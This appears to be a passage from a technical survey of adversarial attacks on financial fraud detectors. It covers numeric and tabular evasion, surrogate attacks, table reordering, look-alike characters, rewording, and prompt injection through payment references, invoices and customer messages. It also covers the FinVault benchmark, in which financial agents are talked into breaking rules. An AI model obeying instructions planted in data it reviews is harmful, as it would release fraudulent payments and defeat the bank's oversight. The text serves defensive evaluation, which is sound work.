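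A better constraint set starts with the fields that the adversary cannot change and fixes them. It then adds rules of format: amounts are positive and come in whole cents, and a payment has exactly one country. Accounting and contract rules tie fields together. For a loan of size L over t months at monthly interest rate r, the instalment must equal

L × r(1 + r)ᵗ ÷ [(1 + r)ᵗ − 1].

A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. A borrower who asks for $9,000 instead must also list the instalment as $298.93, or a basic validity check will reject the application before any model scores it.

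In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the treatment of such rules matters. They attacked a small neural network on Lending Club loans, where the task is to predict default, and on IEEE-CIS payments. The table gives the average number of test records whose predicted class changed while every rule still held.

| How the test treats the rules | Lending Club loans | IEEE-CIS payments |
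|---|---|---|
| Attack freely, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repair the record after every step of the attack | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Also freeze fields the adversary cannot change | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

An adversary who kept to the rules from the start succeeded hundreds of times more often than the attack in the first test, which was bad at producing valid loans. The first test alone would therefore make the loan model look almost perfectly safe.

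Freezing fields helped the attack on loans by making every changed record valid. The published rates imply that about 2,830 predictions changed in each of the last two tests, but without the freeze, roughly a quarter of the changed records broke some rule that the repair step did not cover. On the IEEE-CIS data, the freeze removed nearly all the successful attacks because the model relied mostly on fields that a payer does not set. Some of those internal fields may still change with a payer's behaviour, in which case the figure of 4.3 is too low. Zeng, Bi and colleagues kept ε = 0.1 throughout and describe it as a stress test, not a model of what an attack costs.

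Melo and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, replaced ε with scores for how hard each change is for the attacker, informed by interviews with experts. On a scale where the largest possible change scores 100, disguising the network scores 3 and disguising the location 4. Changing the time scores up to 18, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a different stolen card 49. They call the values illustrative. The scores for time look doubtful, because their formula gives a one-hour delay about 13 and a one-week delay only 18, although a stolen card is far more likely to stop working within a week than within an hour.

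*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes learning the rules from the data when nobody has written them down. This needs care, because a pattern that held in every past payment may be only a habit that an adversary can break.

### What the adversary can see

| Access | What the adversary can do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the model | Test every edit in private | An insider |
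| Scores | See which of two rejected versions came closer | A client with access to the bank's risk scores |
| Decisions only | Learn whether one version passed | Any customer |
| A surrogate model | Test edits in private, with some errors | Someone with old or leaked payment data |

Researchers often call the first level "white-box" and the others "black-box", but "black-box" is ambiguous. The black-box adversary in Kireev and colleagues' work gets the model's score for any record they submit, while the one in *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) gets only the predicted class. A threat model should therefore state exactly which outputs the adversary can see.

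Carminati and colleagues compared several levels of attacker knowledge, using real transfers from one banking group with simulated frauds added. Their attacker trained a surrogate model, sent only the transfers that the surrogate passed, and needed about a month of each victim's past payments. Against a random forest, an attacker with only the group's older data got 60% to 63% of the submitted transfers through. Knowing how the bank computed its features or having its training data did not reliably raise that rate, but having an exact copy of the detector raised it to 100%. In this test, keeping the trained model secret protected the bank much more than keeping the feature list secret.

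The quality of a surrogate depends on the data used to train it. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) designs changes on a logistic regression and tests them on a random forest trained on the same dataset, which favours the attacker. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that most card fraudsters could obtain labelled payments or the cardholder's history. The thief in the example can see the account's history, however, because the online banking site shows past transfers to anyone who logs in.

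If a bank builds its detector on a public language model, a thief can download the same model, but not the bank's prompt, threshold or past cases. A bank that shows customers the model's written explanation for a decision reveals much more than the decision alone would.

### Why each attempt costs something

Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90% against classifiers, some of them built on language models, when the attacker sees only the classifier's decisions. Their method submits trial versions until one works, and failed attempts carry no penalty. With payments, however, each trial is itself a crime, so there is no difference between query time and attack time, as Lunghi and colleagues put it.

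A fraudster whose payment is declined learns that one combination of fields failed, but not which field was responsible. The payment may even have been declined for an unrelated reason, such as a spending limit. Each failed attempt may also lose the fraudster the card, alert its owner and give the bank a new labelled example of fraud. The risk of detection accumulates over repeated attempts. Carminati and colleagues found that when the attacker aimed to send 20 transfers of €2,500 from each victim's account, 63% of the submitted transfers got past the random forest, but the bank still detected 93% of the attacks.

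The fraudster therefore has to divide a limited supply of cards between trying new versions to learn what passes and using the best version found so far. Suppose a fraudster has ten stolen cards, can use each once, and knows a version that takes €400 and passes 30% of the time. Using it on every card brings in €1,200 on average. If three cards go on experiments that earn nothing, the other seven need a version that passes 43% of the time to bring in the same amount. With 1,000 cards, the same three experiments pay off if they raise the rate from 30% to 30.1%. A large criminal group can experiment far more than a lone thief, so the threat model should include the number of attempts.

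FRAUD-RLA automates this choice with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Lunghi and colleagues divide a payment's fields into those the fraudster controls, those they know but cannot change, and those they cannot see. In each round, the program receives the known fields and draws values for the controllable ones from a bell-shaped distribution. It submits the payment and earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. The program then adjusts the distribution to favour values that worked, trying more varied values when the distribution is wide and staying close to successful ones when it is narrow.

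They tested it on simulated card payments against two tabular models, a random forest and a neural network. The table gives the cumulative share of attempts that passed.

| Detector | Fields based on history | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Controllable | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest | Hidden from the fraudster | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network | Controllable | 72% | 86% | 89% |
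| Neural network | Hidden from the fraudster | 80% | 93% | 97% |

In the first row, about 255 of the first 300 payments failed while the program explored, and in Lunghi and colleagues' model a blocked payment can also make the card unusable. A simpler attack that imitated 1,000 past transactions passed 85% of the time from the start, so stolen data can replace a lot of trial and error. When the history fields were hidden, the program learned almost nothing useful against the random forest but still beat the neural network easily. The choice of model mattered a lot, even though both detectors had caught about 81% of the original frauds.

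These figures probably overstate the danger in one respect, because the detectors stayed fixed while the program learned. They also don't measure how much money a fraudster would gain. The program earns the same reward for any payment that passes, so it could do well by making purchases too small to be worth a fraudster's effort.

### Attacks across a system's life

So far the thief has changed only the payment under review. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, by Zeng and colleagues, lists seventeen types of attack on financial AI, grouped by the stage at which they enter the system.

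| Stage | Target or method | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Training and updating | Poisoned data | S1 labels; S2 features; S3 whole records |
| | Poisoned model updates, where institutions train a shared model | S4 the whole update; S5 selected parts of it; S6 hidden triggers |
| Deployment and inference | Changed inputs | S7 direct edits to a few values; S8 one calculated step; S9 repeated optimisation; S10 edits designed on a surrogate |
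| Operation and monitoring | Prompt injection | S11 characters; S12 words and phrases; S13 whole instructions; S14 instructions in outside material |
| | Deepfakes in identity checks | S15 invented faces; S16 transferred faces or features; S17 media designed to defeat forgery detection |

The list helps find gaps, but it can't replace the table of fields. S7 to S10 differ mainly in how the adversary finds an edit, and a payment that reaches the bank looks the same whichever method produced it. The stages also fit language models imperfectly. An instruction in a payment reference belongs to the third stage, although the detector processes it at the same time as the amount. A false label on one of the 20 retrieved cases resembles S1, but it can affect a decision without any training.

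### A threat model for the example

The template below combines these choices for the €4,800 transfer. Its prices and limits are invented, and a bank would replace them with its own.

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Hold or release an outgoing transfer; hold at a score of 4 or 5 |
| Adversary and goal | A thief with a stolen login who wants the transfer released; no help from bank staff |
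| Gain and budget | €4,800 at most; the thief wants at least €500 in profit, so will spend up to €4,300 |
| Fields set directly | Amount, time, payee account, reference, location of the connection |
| Fields moved indirectly | New payee, 24-hour count and total, ratio to the usual transfer; the tester recomputes these after every edit |
| Fixed fields | SIM date; name match for any given account |
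| Validity rules | Positive amounts in whole cents, within the balance; country agrees with the account number; totals agree with the payments; reference fits its length limit |
| Lowest plausible costs | Lost takings in full; €100 to send at noon; €700 for a domestic account; nothing to reword the reference |
| Knowledge | The customer's past transfers and the general design; possibly the same public language model; not the prompt, threshold or retrieved cases |
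| Feedback | Released or held, with no score or reason |
| Attempts | Three per login before the bank locks the account; 50 stolen logins |
| Period | One week, with the detector and its past cases unchanged |
| Attacks in scope | Changed inputs (S7 to S10) and text in the reference (S11 to S14) |
| Attacks out of scope | Poisoning (S1 to S6) and deepfakes (S15 to S17), which need separate threat models |
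| Result to report | Share of frauds that the bank still holds when the thief uses the best edit found within these limits |

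## Attacks that change numbers, categories and order

The thief in the threat model can choose the amount, time and payee of the €4,800 transfer. Whether changing them gets the transfer released depends on how much they affect the score compared with the fields the thief can't change. The payment reference is a separate problem because its text can also contain instructions to the model.

A detector with only two fields shows the arithmetic. Let a be the amount, in standard deviations above the bank's average, and let h be the distance of the transfer's hour from the average hour, also in standard deviations. The bank holds any transfer that scores 3 or more on

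score = 0.5a + 0.5h.

At 2 a.m., the transfer has a = 5.0 and h = 3.0, so it scores 4.0 and the bank holds it. At noon, h is only 0.5, so the score drops to 2.75 and the thief gets the full €4,800.

Suppose the second field is instead a warning from the phone company, which equals 3.0 if the customer's SIM card changed in the past day. The thief cannot alter this field, so they have to reduce the amount.

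| Second field | Weight | Score at €4,800 | What the thief must do to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of the transfer | 0.5 | 4.0 | Send it at noon |
| Recent SIM change | 0.5 | 4.0 | Send less than €3,000 |
| Recent SIM change | 1.0 | 5.5 | Send less than €300 |

A fixed field blocks the attack only if it has enough weight. At a weight of 0.5, the thief still takes almost €3,000. At 1.0, the warning reaches the threshold whatever the amount, and the most the thief can take is less than the €500 profit they want under the threat model. The higher weight also causes more false alarms for honest customers with new phones. In *FraudBench*, by Zeng and colleagues, freezing internal fields similarly blocked nearly all attacks on the IEEE-CIS payments.

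### Many small changes at once

Real detectors use dozens or hundreds of fields, so an adversary may not need a large change in any of them. If a linear score has weights wⱼ and every field may move by at most ε, the largest possible reduction is

ε × Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

With 100 fields, weights of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, each edit moves the score by 0.01, and all 100 together move it by 1.0. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.1.

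For models that aren't linear, the *fast gradient sign method* applies the same idea to the model's local slope. It calculates how the model's error J would respond to a tiny change in each field, then moves every field by ε in the direction that increases the error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ).

*Foe for Fraud* used this method, with full access to the model, on a logistic regression (a linear score converted to a probability) and the European card payments from 2013. With ε = 2.2, recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56.

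In one published example, the attack changed the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time by 2.2 seconds, which any payer could do. But it also moved 28 other columns by 2.2 each, and these are anonymised mixtures of original fields that the bank never released. Some of them started close to zero, so a change of 2.2 was not small. A payer cannot set such a mixture directly, and outsiders cannot check whether any real payment would produce the altered values. *FraudBench* applies no accounting or format rules to this dataset for the same reason. The experiment shows that the model is sensitive to changes in its inputs, but provides little evidence about what a card thief could achieve.

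The 0.56 figure may overstate the model's robustness. Recall stopped falling when ε went above 2.2, although a longer step in the same direction always lowers a linear score further. Rounding may be the cause. When the model is almost certain of fraud, the computed slope can round to zero, and the attack then leaves the record unchanged.

### Edits that work on more than one model

An adversary who cannot inspect the bank's detector can design edits on a surrogate model instead. These edits often transfer to the detector, because models trained on similar data learn to separate the same groups of records. Their decision boundaries, the lines between records they flag and records they pass, then lie close together, so a change that crosses one will often cross the other. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng and colleagues attribute the success of surrogate attacks to this alignment.

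In *Foe for Fraud*, 34 of the 36 altered payments that had fooled the logistic regression also fooled a random forest trained on the same data. This 94% rate excludes altered payments that failed to fool the logistic regression. The attack set out to disguise the roughly 90 frauds that the logistic regression had originally caught, out of about 98 in the test set, and the 34 payments are about 38% of those 90.

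Transfer attacks matter particularly for tree models, which many banks use. A tree's output changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient and the fast gradient sign method cannot run on it directly. A tester who tried only that method might mistake its failure to run for evidence that the model is safe. Zeng and colleagues therefore don't count gradient results on XGBoost as evidence of robustness.

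An older study, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021), examined whether attacks on sequences of bank transactions transfer from a surrogate model to a target. The target neural networks predicted a client's age group, whether the client would leave the bank, or whether they would default on a loan. None of the tasks was fraud detection. The target was trained on 65% of the data and the attacker's surrogate on the other 35%, so both were trained on clients of the same institution.

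Their most realistic attacks add new transactions at the end and leave past ones unchanged. A merchant category, such as "bookshop" or "cash machine", can't change by a small ε, so the attack shifts the category's embedding in the harmful direction and picks the real category whose embedding is nearest to the result. The table shows the share of predictions that changed after this attack added six transactions for loan default and four for the other tasks.

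| Task | Surrogate of the same type | Surrogate of a different type | Exact copy of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 53% | 70% | 100% |
| Age group, second dataset | 81% | 20% | 95% |
| Client leaving | 54% | 57% | 65% |
| Loan default | 56% | 36% | 86% |

Fursov and colleagues summarise their results by saying that changing two transactions on average gives at least an 80% chance of fooling the model. When the attacker uses a surrogate model, that holds on only one of the four datasets, which is one of the two age datasets. On that dataset, a different attack changed 88% of predictions by adding two transactions to histories that averaged about 43. The same attack changed 55% of predictions on the other age dataset and 45% on the dataset about clients leaving.

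A surrogate of a different type did much worse on two tasks but slightly or clearly better on the others. The target also changed from one kind of recurrent network to another, so the surrogate may not explain the whole difference. The exact copy was the most effective in every row, which agrees with the bank-transfer experiments by Carminati and colleagues described earlier.

These percentages count every changed prediction as a success, even when the model newly marks a reliable borrower as a likely defaulter, so they aren't the attack success rates that matter to a bank. The age models were also only 56% and 66% accurate before the attack, so many of the changed predictions were already wrong.

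The size of the added purchases hardly mattered, because the model relied mostly on merchant categories. In a separate test on the first age dataset, Fursov and colleagues added one transaction and varied the maximum amount from 300 to 100,000. Between 80% and 99% of predictions changed, with no steady trend. A few cheap purchases could therefore be enough. But the attack kept choosing the same 8% of available categories, most of them new to the client, so a fraud detector might well flag the sequence itself.

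### Attacks that need only the decision

Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90% across several kinds of model, but the only language model they tested was RoBERTa, a small, older model that classifies text. They tested it with and without fine-tuning. Their one financial dataset concerns credit card approval, not fraud.

| Model on credit card approval | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success rate |
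|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, not fine-tuned | 53.3% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 97.6% |
| TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables | 78.4% | 96.8% |
| Logistic regression | 74.8% | 97.4% |
| Decision tree | 76.9% | 95.7% |
| Random forest | 80.9% | 95.9% |
| XGBoost | 80.3% | 95.8% |
| CatBoost, another tree method | 82.1% | 96.1% |

The 100% for RoBERTa without fine-tuning is of almost no use to a defender, since the model was barely better than random guessing. The fine-tuned version is a fairer test, and it was about as vulnerable as the others. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that the family of models TabPFN belongs to is generally easier to attack than the best conventional models.

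The attack, which is meant to need only the predicted class, makes random valid changes until that class flips. It then searches for a smaller change between the last version that failed and the first that worked. Finally, it moves fields back towards their original values as long as the class stays flipped.

However, the method chooses which fields to change by their SHAP values, which measure each field's contribution to the model's output. Calculating these values exactly requires comparing the output with and without each field, across every combination of the other fields. With 15 fields, there are 32,768 combinations. Approximations use far fewer, but they still require many outputs. SHAP also normally uses the model's score.

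An attacker who sees only yes-or-no decisions could still calculate SHAP values from them, though the values would be cruder. Either way, ranking the fields needs more access or more queries than the headline implies. The published count covers rounds of editing, up to ten per record, but not the queries used for ranking. Seven of the eight models in the table took an average of the full ten rounds. The thief in the threat model has only three attempts per login, so the results don't show what that thief could do. A thief might rank the fields on a surrogate model instead, but the attack would then depend on whether it transfers to the real one.

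In some of the other datasets, changing an input can change the right answer, so a flipped prediction may be correct. The task in one is to predict which way a balance will tip, given the weights on each side and their distances from the centre, and a different weight can tip it the other way. The same could happen in lending, where an applicant who really pays off a debt changes the record and deserves a different decision. A robustness test should count only edits that leave the true answer unchanged.

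### Company accounts with two goals

A company that wants to look profitable must raise its reported earnings without attracting suspicion, which is harder than a thief's task of getting one payment released. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Kukla and colleagues (2025) used 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed accounting fraud to test whether a company could do both.

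The first goal was to raise earnings per share, and the second was to lower the M-score. The M-score is a published formula that combines eight ratios from a company's accounts, such as sales growth. A score above −1.78 suggests that the company is manipulating its earnings. The attack involved no language model, and the attacker knew both formulas in full.

The goals conflict because the M-score rises when a company reports profits that bring in no cash. Its largest weight, 4.679, applies to net income minus operating cash flow, divided by total assets. If a company invents income worth 1% of its assets, that term alone adds about 0.047 to the score. An attack that only raised earnings achieved both goals in 9% to 13% of company years, and one that only lowered the M-score did so in 2% to 5%.

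Raff and colleagues instead check at each step which goal is further behind and focus mostly on it. They compare progress on a logarithmic scale because raw changes in earnings can be far larger than changes in the M-score. Two accountants and a lawyer helped define the permitted edits, all of which resemble known frauds, such as moving costs between categories or recording sales that never happened. Each edit also changes the linked accounts, so the totals still balance.

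| Largest change to any account | Years with higher earnings and a lower M-score | Average change in M-score | Average change in earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | −9% | +33% |
| 10% | 61% | −12% | +43% |
| 20% | 66% | −14% | +52% |
| 40% | 64% | −16% | +58% |

In the abstract, Raff and colleagues write that in about half of cases a company could inflate earnings by 100% to 200% while cutting its fraud score by 15%. The averages in the table are much lower, and the success rate of about half comes from the tightest limit, while a 15% cut needs one of the loosest.

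The percentages are also unusual because they divide the change by the average size of the old and new values. A rise from $1.00 to $1.81 per share counts as 58%, and a tripling of earnings counts as 100%. Any move from a loss to a profit counts as 200%, even from a loss of one cent to a profit of one cent. Companies in distress often report losses, so some of the largest figures may reflect small changes around zero.

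More importantly for screening, the study counts any fall in the M-score as a success. A 15% fall on this measure would take a company from −1.50 to about −1.74, which is still on the suspicious side of −1.78. The results therefore don't show how many companies would escape the screen. They do show that a company can invent profits and still look less suspicious on a widely used fraud formula, even with no account changed by more than 5%.

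Raff and colleagues also tested the edits on the S-score, another fraud formula, which the attack had not been designed around. The score moved in the company's favour in 53% to 56% of years, little more than chance. All three measures moved the company's way in 27% to 37% of years, and that share rose to between 43% and 63% when the attack included the S-score from the start. A second formula therefore offers some protection, but much less if the company knows about it. Auditors remain a separate obstacle, because the attack produces no invoices or bank statements to support the altered figures.

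### Numbers written as text

Serialization changes how a small numerical edit affects a detector. A linear detector scores €4,801 almost the same as €4,800. A language model processes the amounts as tokens instead of quantities, so two neighbouring numbers may have different effects on its output.

At the example bank, the AnoLLM serialization described earlier writes €9,254 as 9.9 and €9,256 as 10.0. The €2 difference changes the digits and possibly the number of tokens, and the probability of the row may jump. Rounding hides most tiny edits from the model, but an edit that crosses a rounding boundary could have an unpredictable effect.

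Direct evidence comes from tests that change how values appear but not the values themselves. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) ran seven models on 5,059 records from ReTabAD, a benchmark for anomalies in tables. Three were ordinary language models, and four were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Each model judged every record in its original form and under eight types of rewrite that kept the content but changed, for example, the table format or column order.

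| Model | AUC | Decisions that changed under at least one rewrite | The same, among the 25% most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-27B (decision model) | 0.812 | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 0.805 | 29.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.773 | 63.4% | 47.6% |
| Clef (decision model) | 0.747 | 25.8% | 0.7% |
| Jev (decision model) | 0.746 | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.710 | 23.3% | 4.8% |
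| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.610 | 53.4% | 45.9% |

Some of GPT-6 Luna's changes are random, because it ran at a setting where identical requests can get different answers. The other ordinary models ran without that randomness. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues measured the ordinary models' confidence by how often ten repeated answers agreed.

Overall performance scores don't reveal most of these changes. On a related classification task, some models changed about a third of their decisions while their F1 score, averaged over the classes, moved by less than a point. The changes fell mainly on borderline records, which a model gets right about as often as wrong. They still matter in fraud detection, because an adversary who makes the smallest edit that works will usually bring a record just below the threshold, where the layout is most likely to decide the outcome.

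The order of the permitted answers can also affect a model's decisions. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the order of "normal" and "anomalous", GPT-6 Luna Decisions changed 22% of its anomaly decisions. Across its tasks, nearly all such changes were to the answer that now came first. *Robustness is Important* (2025) had earlier reported a similar weakness in language models that predict values from a table. Their predictions changed with column names, column order, row order and data format, none of which should affect the result.

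### Reordering rows and columns

Those tests use a few fixed rewrites, but Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, searched for the worst possible order of a table's rows and columns. Their task was question answering, where a model reads a table and answers questions such as "Which competition had the largest average attendance?" They removed questions that depend on position, such as those about the first row.

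The rows and columns of an eight-by-eight table can be arranged in about 1.6 billion ways, too many to try. The attack starts with a blend of many orders, adjusts it gradually using the model's gradients, and then converts it into the nearest real order. This requires access to the model's internals. For closed models, Dong and colleagues used a simpler search that tries several orders, keeps the most damaging and recombines them, using 30 queries per question.

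The table gives results on TATQA, a set of questions about financial reports. Another language model, Gemini 2.5, scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the reference answer.

| Model | Original order | One random order | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

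A single random shuffle caused most of the damage, so an attacker would have little need for the sophisticated search. Column order mattered more than row order. Reversing the columns cut GPT-4o's score to 0.78, while reversing the rows cut it only to 0.95. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because the model receives the table row by row. Moving a column changes the text of every row, while moving a row leaves its text intact.

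They also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered one question. After the reordering, attention to the two cells that held the answer fell to less than a third of its earlier level, and the model gave more weight to unrelated rows. This is a plausible explanation, though it rests on one example.

Some of the drop on financial tables may come from losing information that a human reader would also need. These tables often group rows under a heading or put a total beneath its parts, and shuffling them can remove that information. The models are also old by late 2026, although Zhang and colleagues found that newer ones still depend on layout.

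The risk from reordering depends on who controls the order. A bank writes each payment into its own template, so a payer cannot reorder fields such as the amount and the country. But a supplier chooses the order of lines on an invoice, and an employee who prepares a ledger file may choose the order of its entries. A launderer decides when to make each transfer, which affects its place in a list sorted by time. None of these experiments reordered invoices or ledgers to hide fraud, so the size of the risk is unknown.

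In a detector that retrieves past cases, such as FinFRE-RAG, the payment's own values determine which cases appear in the prompt and may affect their order. A thief who lowers the amount therefore changes both the record under review and the examples that the model compares it with. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on general classification tasks, just rearranging or reformatting the same 16 labelled examples changed 7% to 12% of the decision models' answers and 15% of Llama-3.3-70B's.

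## Attacks that change wording or add instructions

The payment reference is the easiest field for the thief to change. In the threat model, the thief can freely reword "roof repair" without changing the amount, time or payee. The thief can use the reference in three ways.

A thief can alter characters in a payment reference, for example by swapping a letter for a look-alike from another alphabet. A person still reads "roof repair", but the model receives different tokens. The thief can also keep the meaning and change the words, perhaps to "home maintenance", to avoid phrases that the model associates with fraud. A third method is prompt injection, in which the thief writes an instruction and hopes that the model follows it. A bank has to test for each of these separately, because software that converts look-alike letters back to ordinary ones would not change a reworded reference or a plainly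 written instruction.

### How outside text reaches the prompt

| Text | Who writes it | How it gets into the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Payment reference | The payer | The bank stores it with the payment, and the serialization template copies it |
| Invoice | The supplier | Software extracts the text from a PDF, including any that is too small or pale for a person to notice |
| Customer message | The customer, or someone posing as them | A case system attaches it to an alert, and an agent or assistant retrieves it |
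| Company filing | Management | Software splits it into passages, and a search selects some of them |

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) publish a complete prompt of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*. They trained language models to detect card fraud in real orders from a Chinese payment company. The prompt first assigns the model the role of a fraud assessor and lists the steps of the analysis. The order comes next, between two tags, and the prompt ends with the answer format, a written reason followed by "True" or "False".

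The order includes product descriptions and the customer's name, email address and shipping address. Lin and colleagues want the model to use this text, but the customer writes much of it, and the published template doesn't tell the model to ignore instructions inside the order.

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. A database program can keep commands separate from data, so it doesn't treat the surname "Delete" as a command, but a language model has no such built-in separation. Tags and special markers show where the order begins and ends, but they are tokens too. The model has only learned in training to give some parts of a prompt more authority than others, and it can get this wrong. Zeng and colleagues call this problem control-data confusion in their survey of attacks on financial AI.

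Ignoring every instruction in the data wouldn't work, because legitimate documents often contain instructions too. A supplier may ask for payment within 30 days on an invoice, and a customer may ask the bank to treat a second payment as a mistake. The model has to interpret such requests without carrying them out.

### Altered characters

A language model learns what "profit" means from the tokens that normally represent it. If an attacker replaces one letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, a person still reads "profit", but the word may split into rare tokens that carry little meaning for the model. Attackers can also hide text in a document so that the model receives words a person can't see on the page.

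The best evidence from finance comes from news headlines. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports that Rizvani and colleagues altered one day of headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text. The alterations fooled FinBERT 67% or 99% of the time, depending on the type. FinBERT is a small language model that labels financial text as positive, negative or neutral. In a simulated trading system that combined a price forecast with the output of a sentiment model, the altered headlines reduced the annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 in the worst case.

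The same trick could backfire against fraud detectors such as AnoLLM, which scores a record by how improbable its text is. A strange character in a reference would probably make the record look more suspicious. The trick is a greater risk where software matches text exactly, because one changed letter could stop a search from linking a supplier to its earlier cases.

Altered characters can also hide an instruction from a filter. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which text hidden inside emoji got past injection detectors every time on two datasets, although language models could still read it. A payment system that accepts only basic letters and digits blocks this method in payment references, but emails and PDF invoices rarely have such limits.

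### Rewording that keeps the meaning

In an early test of language models as detectors, *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite scam messages in a more neutral and professional tone. They then gave the rewritten messages to three models, along with a few labelled examples of ordinary scams. Recall fell from 82% to 67% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 85% to 72% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 85% to 70% for Llama 3.1 8B.

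With only 126 altered messages, each of the lower figures has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The rewriting also changed more than tone, because Chang and colleagues told GPT-4 to remove urgent requests and unusual payment demands. In one published pair, a loan at 2% interest became a loan at 2% to 8%. Some of these messages may have been harder to detect because they contained less of the scam.

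All three models are now obsolete. Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a larger dataset that included altered scams. Their follow-up paper, *Scam Shield*, reports that the model then beat the other two on such messages.

Rewording is also cheap and fast. In *Talking Like a Phisher*, Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 609 transcripts of real Korean scam calls, disguising suspicious phrases and adding friendly small talk. Each rewrite cost about $0.007 and took under nine seconds. None of the four commercial models they tried refused the task.

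The targets were ten conventional classifiers that count words, not language models. Their average accuracy fell from 97.7% to 81.4%, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. The first covers scams and ordinary conversations, while the second covers only scams, so it measures recall. Results varied widely by classifier, with a random forest still catching 96% of the rewritten calls and gradient boosting catching 65%.

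Small talk is effective against these classifiers because it dilutes the telltale words. A language model should be less vulnerable because it also uses context. It is unclear whether the rewritten calls would still deceive anyone. In the published example, an account of a fraud investigation becomes a vague chat about bank accounts. Li and colleagues measured similarity of meaning with software and did not test the scripts on people.

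*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents ChameleonAttack, a much stronger attack that uses the model's inner workings. It adds text to the end of a passage to change the model's answer. The method first treats each added token as a blend of the whole vocabulary and uses the model's gradients to adjust that blend. It then narrows each blend to a single token. The result is usually gibberish, so another language model rewrites it as fluent text.

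The attack succeeded 84.5% to 93.4% of the time on four small models that label the sentiment of financial text, with the highest rate on FinBERT for positive tweets about financial news. It also worked on larger models inside agents. It cut the accuracy of FinRobot, a share research agent, from 0.89 to 0.36 when the agent was running on Qwen3-8B.

These rates depend on full access to the model. When Liu and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a random one, success against FinBERT on one dataset fell from 92.5% to 12.3%. An older attack that only swaps words for synonyms succeeded 6% to 9% of the time. An outsider would therefore do much worse, unless the bank uses a public model that the outsider can download.

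The attack also may not always preserve meaning as claimed, because the text it adds can change the right answer. If it adds a sentence about a large new order to a report of falling profits, a switch from "negative" to "neutral" may be correct. Liu and colleagues checked meaning with a similarity score and had a language model rate how natural the text sounded.

Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, ran the opposite test: they changed the meaning of a sentence and checked whether FinBERT's label changed. In 317 sentences from financial news, a language model replaced a key term with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss", and kept the names and numbers the same. FinBERT kept its original label for 288 of them, or 91%. For example, it gave a positive label both to news that a company's operating profit rose and to news that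 its operating cost rose by the same amount.

The swap left the number of tokens unchanged in 96% of the sentences, and FinBERT failed about as often on the rest, so a change in length doesn't explain the result. More likely, the model relies on familiar patterns such as "rose to" and gives too little weight to what rose. But the test assumes that every swap reverses the correct label, which is sometimes debatable, since costs often rise when a business grows.

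This experiment suggests a weakness that a company could exploit by reporting bad figures in the phrasing usually used for good ones. It doesn't measure evasion, because someone evading a detector normally wants to change the label while keeping the meaning.

### Instructions and pretexts

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could talk financial agents into breaking rules. It used 31 simulated workplaces for tasks such as loan approval, insurance claims and cross-border transfers. In each one, the agent has tools and a database it can change. The benchmark covers 107 vulnerabilities, such as approving a loan above the limit, and attacks each in eight ways, for 856 attacks in total. An attack succeeds if the agent breaks the targeted rule, which the benchmark checks mainly from the tools the agent calls and the changes it makes.

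| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Vulnerabilities where at least one of the eight attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
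| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

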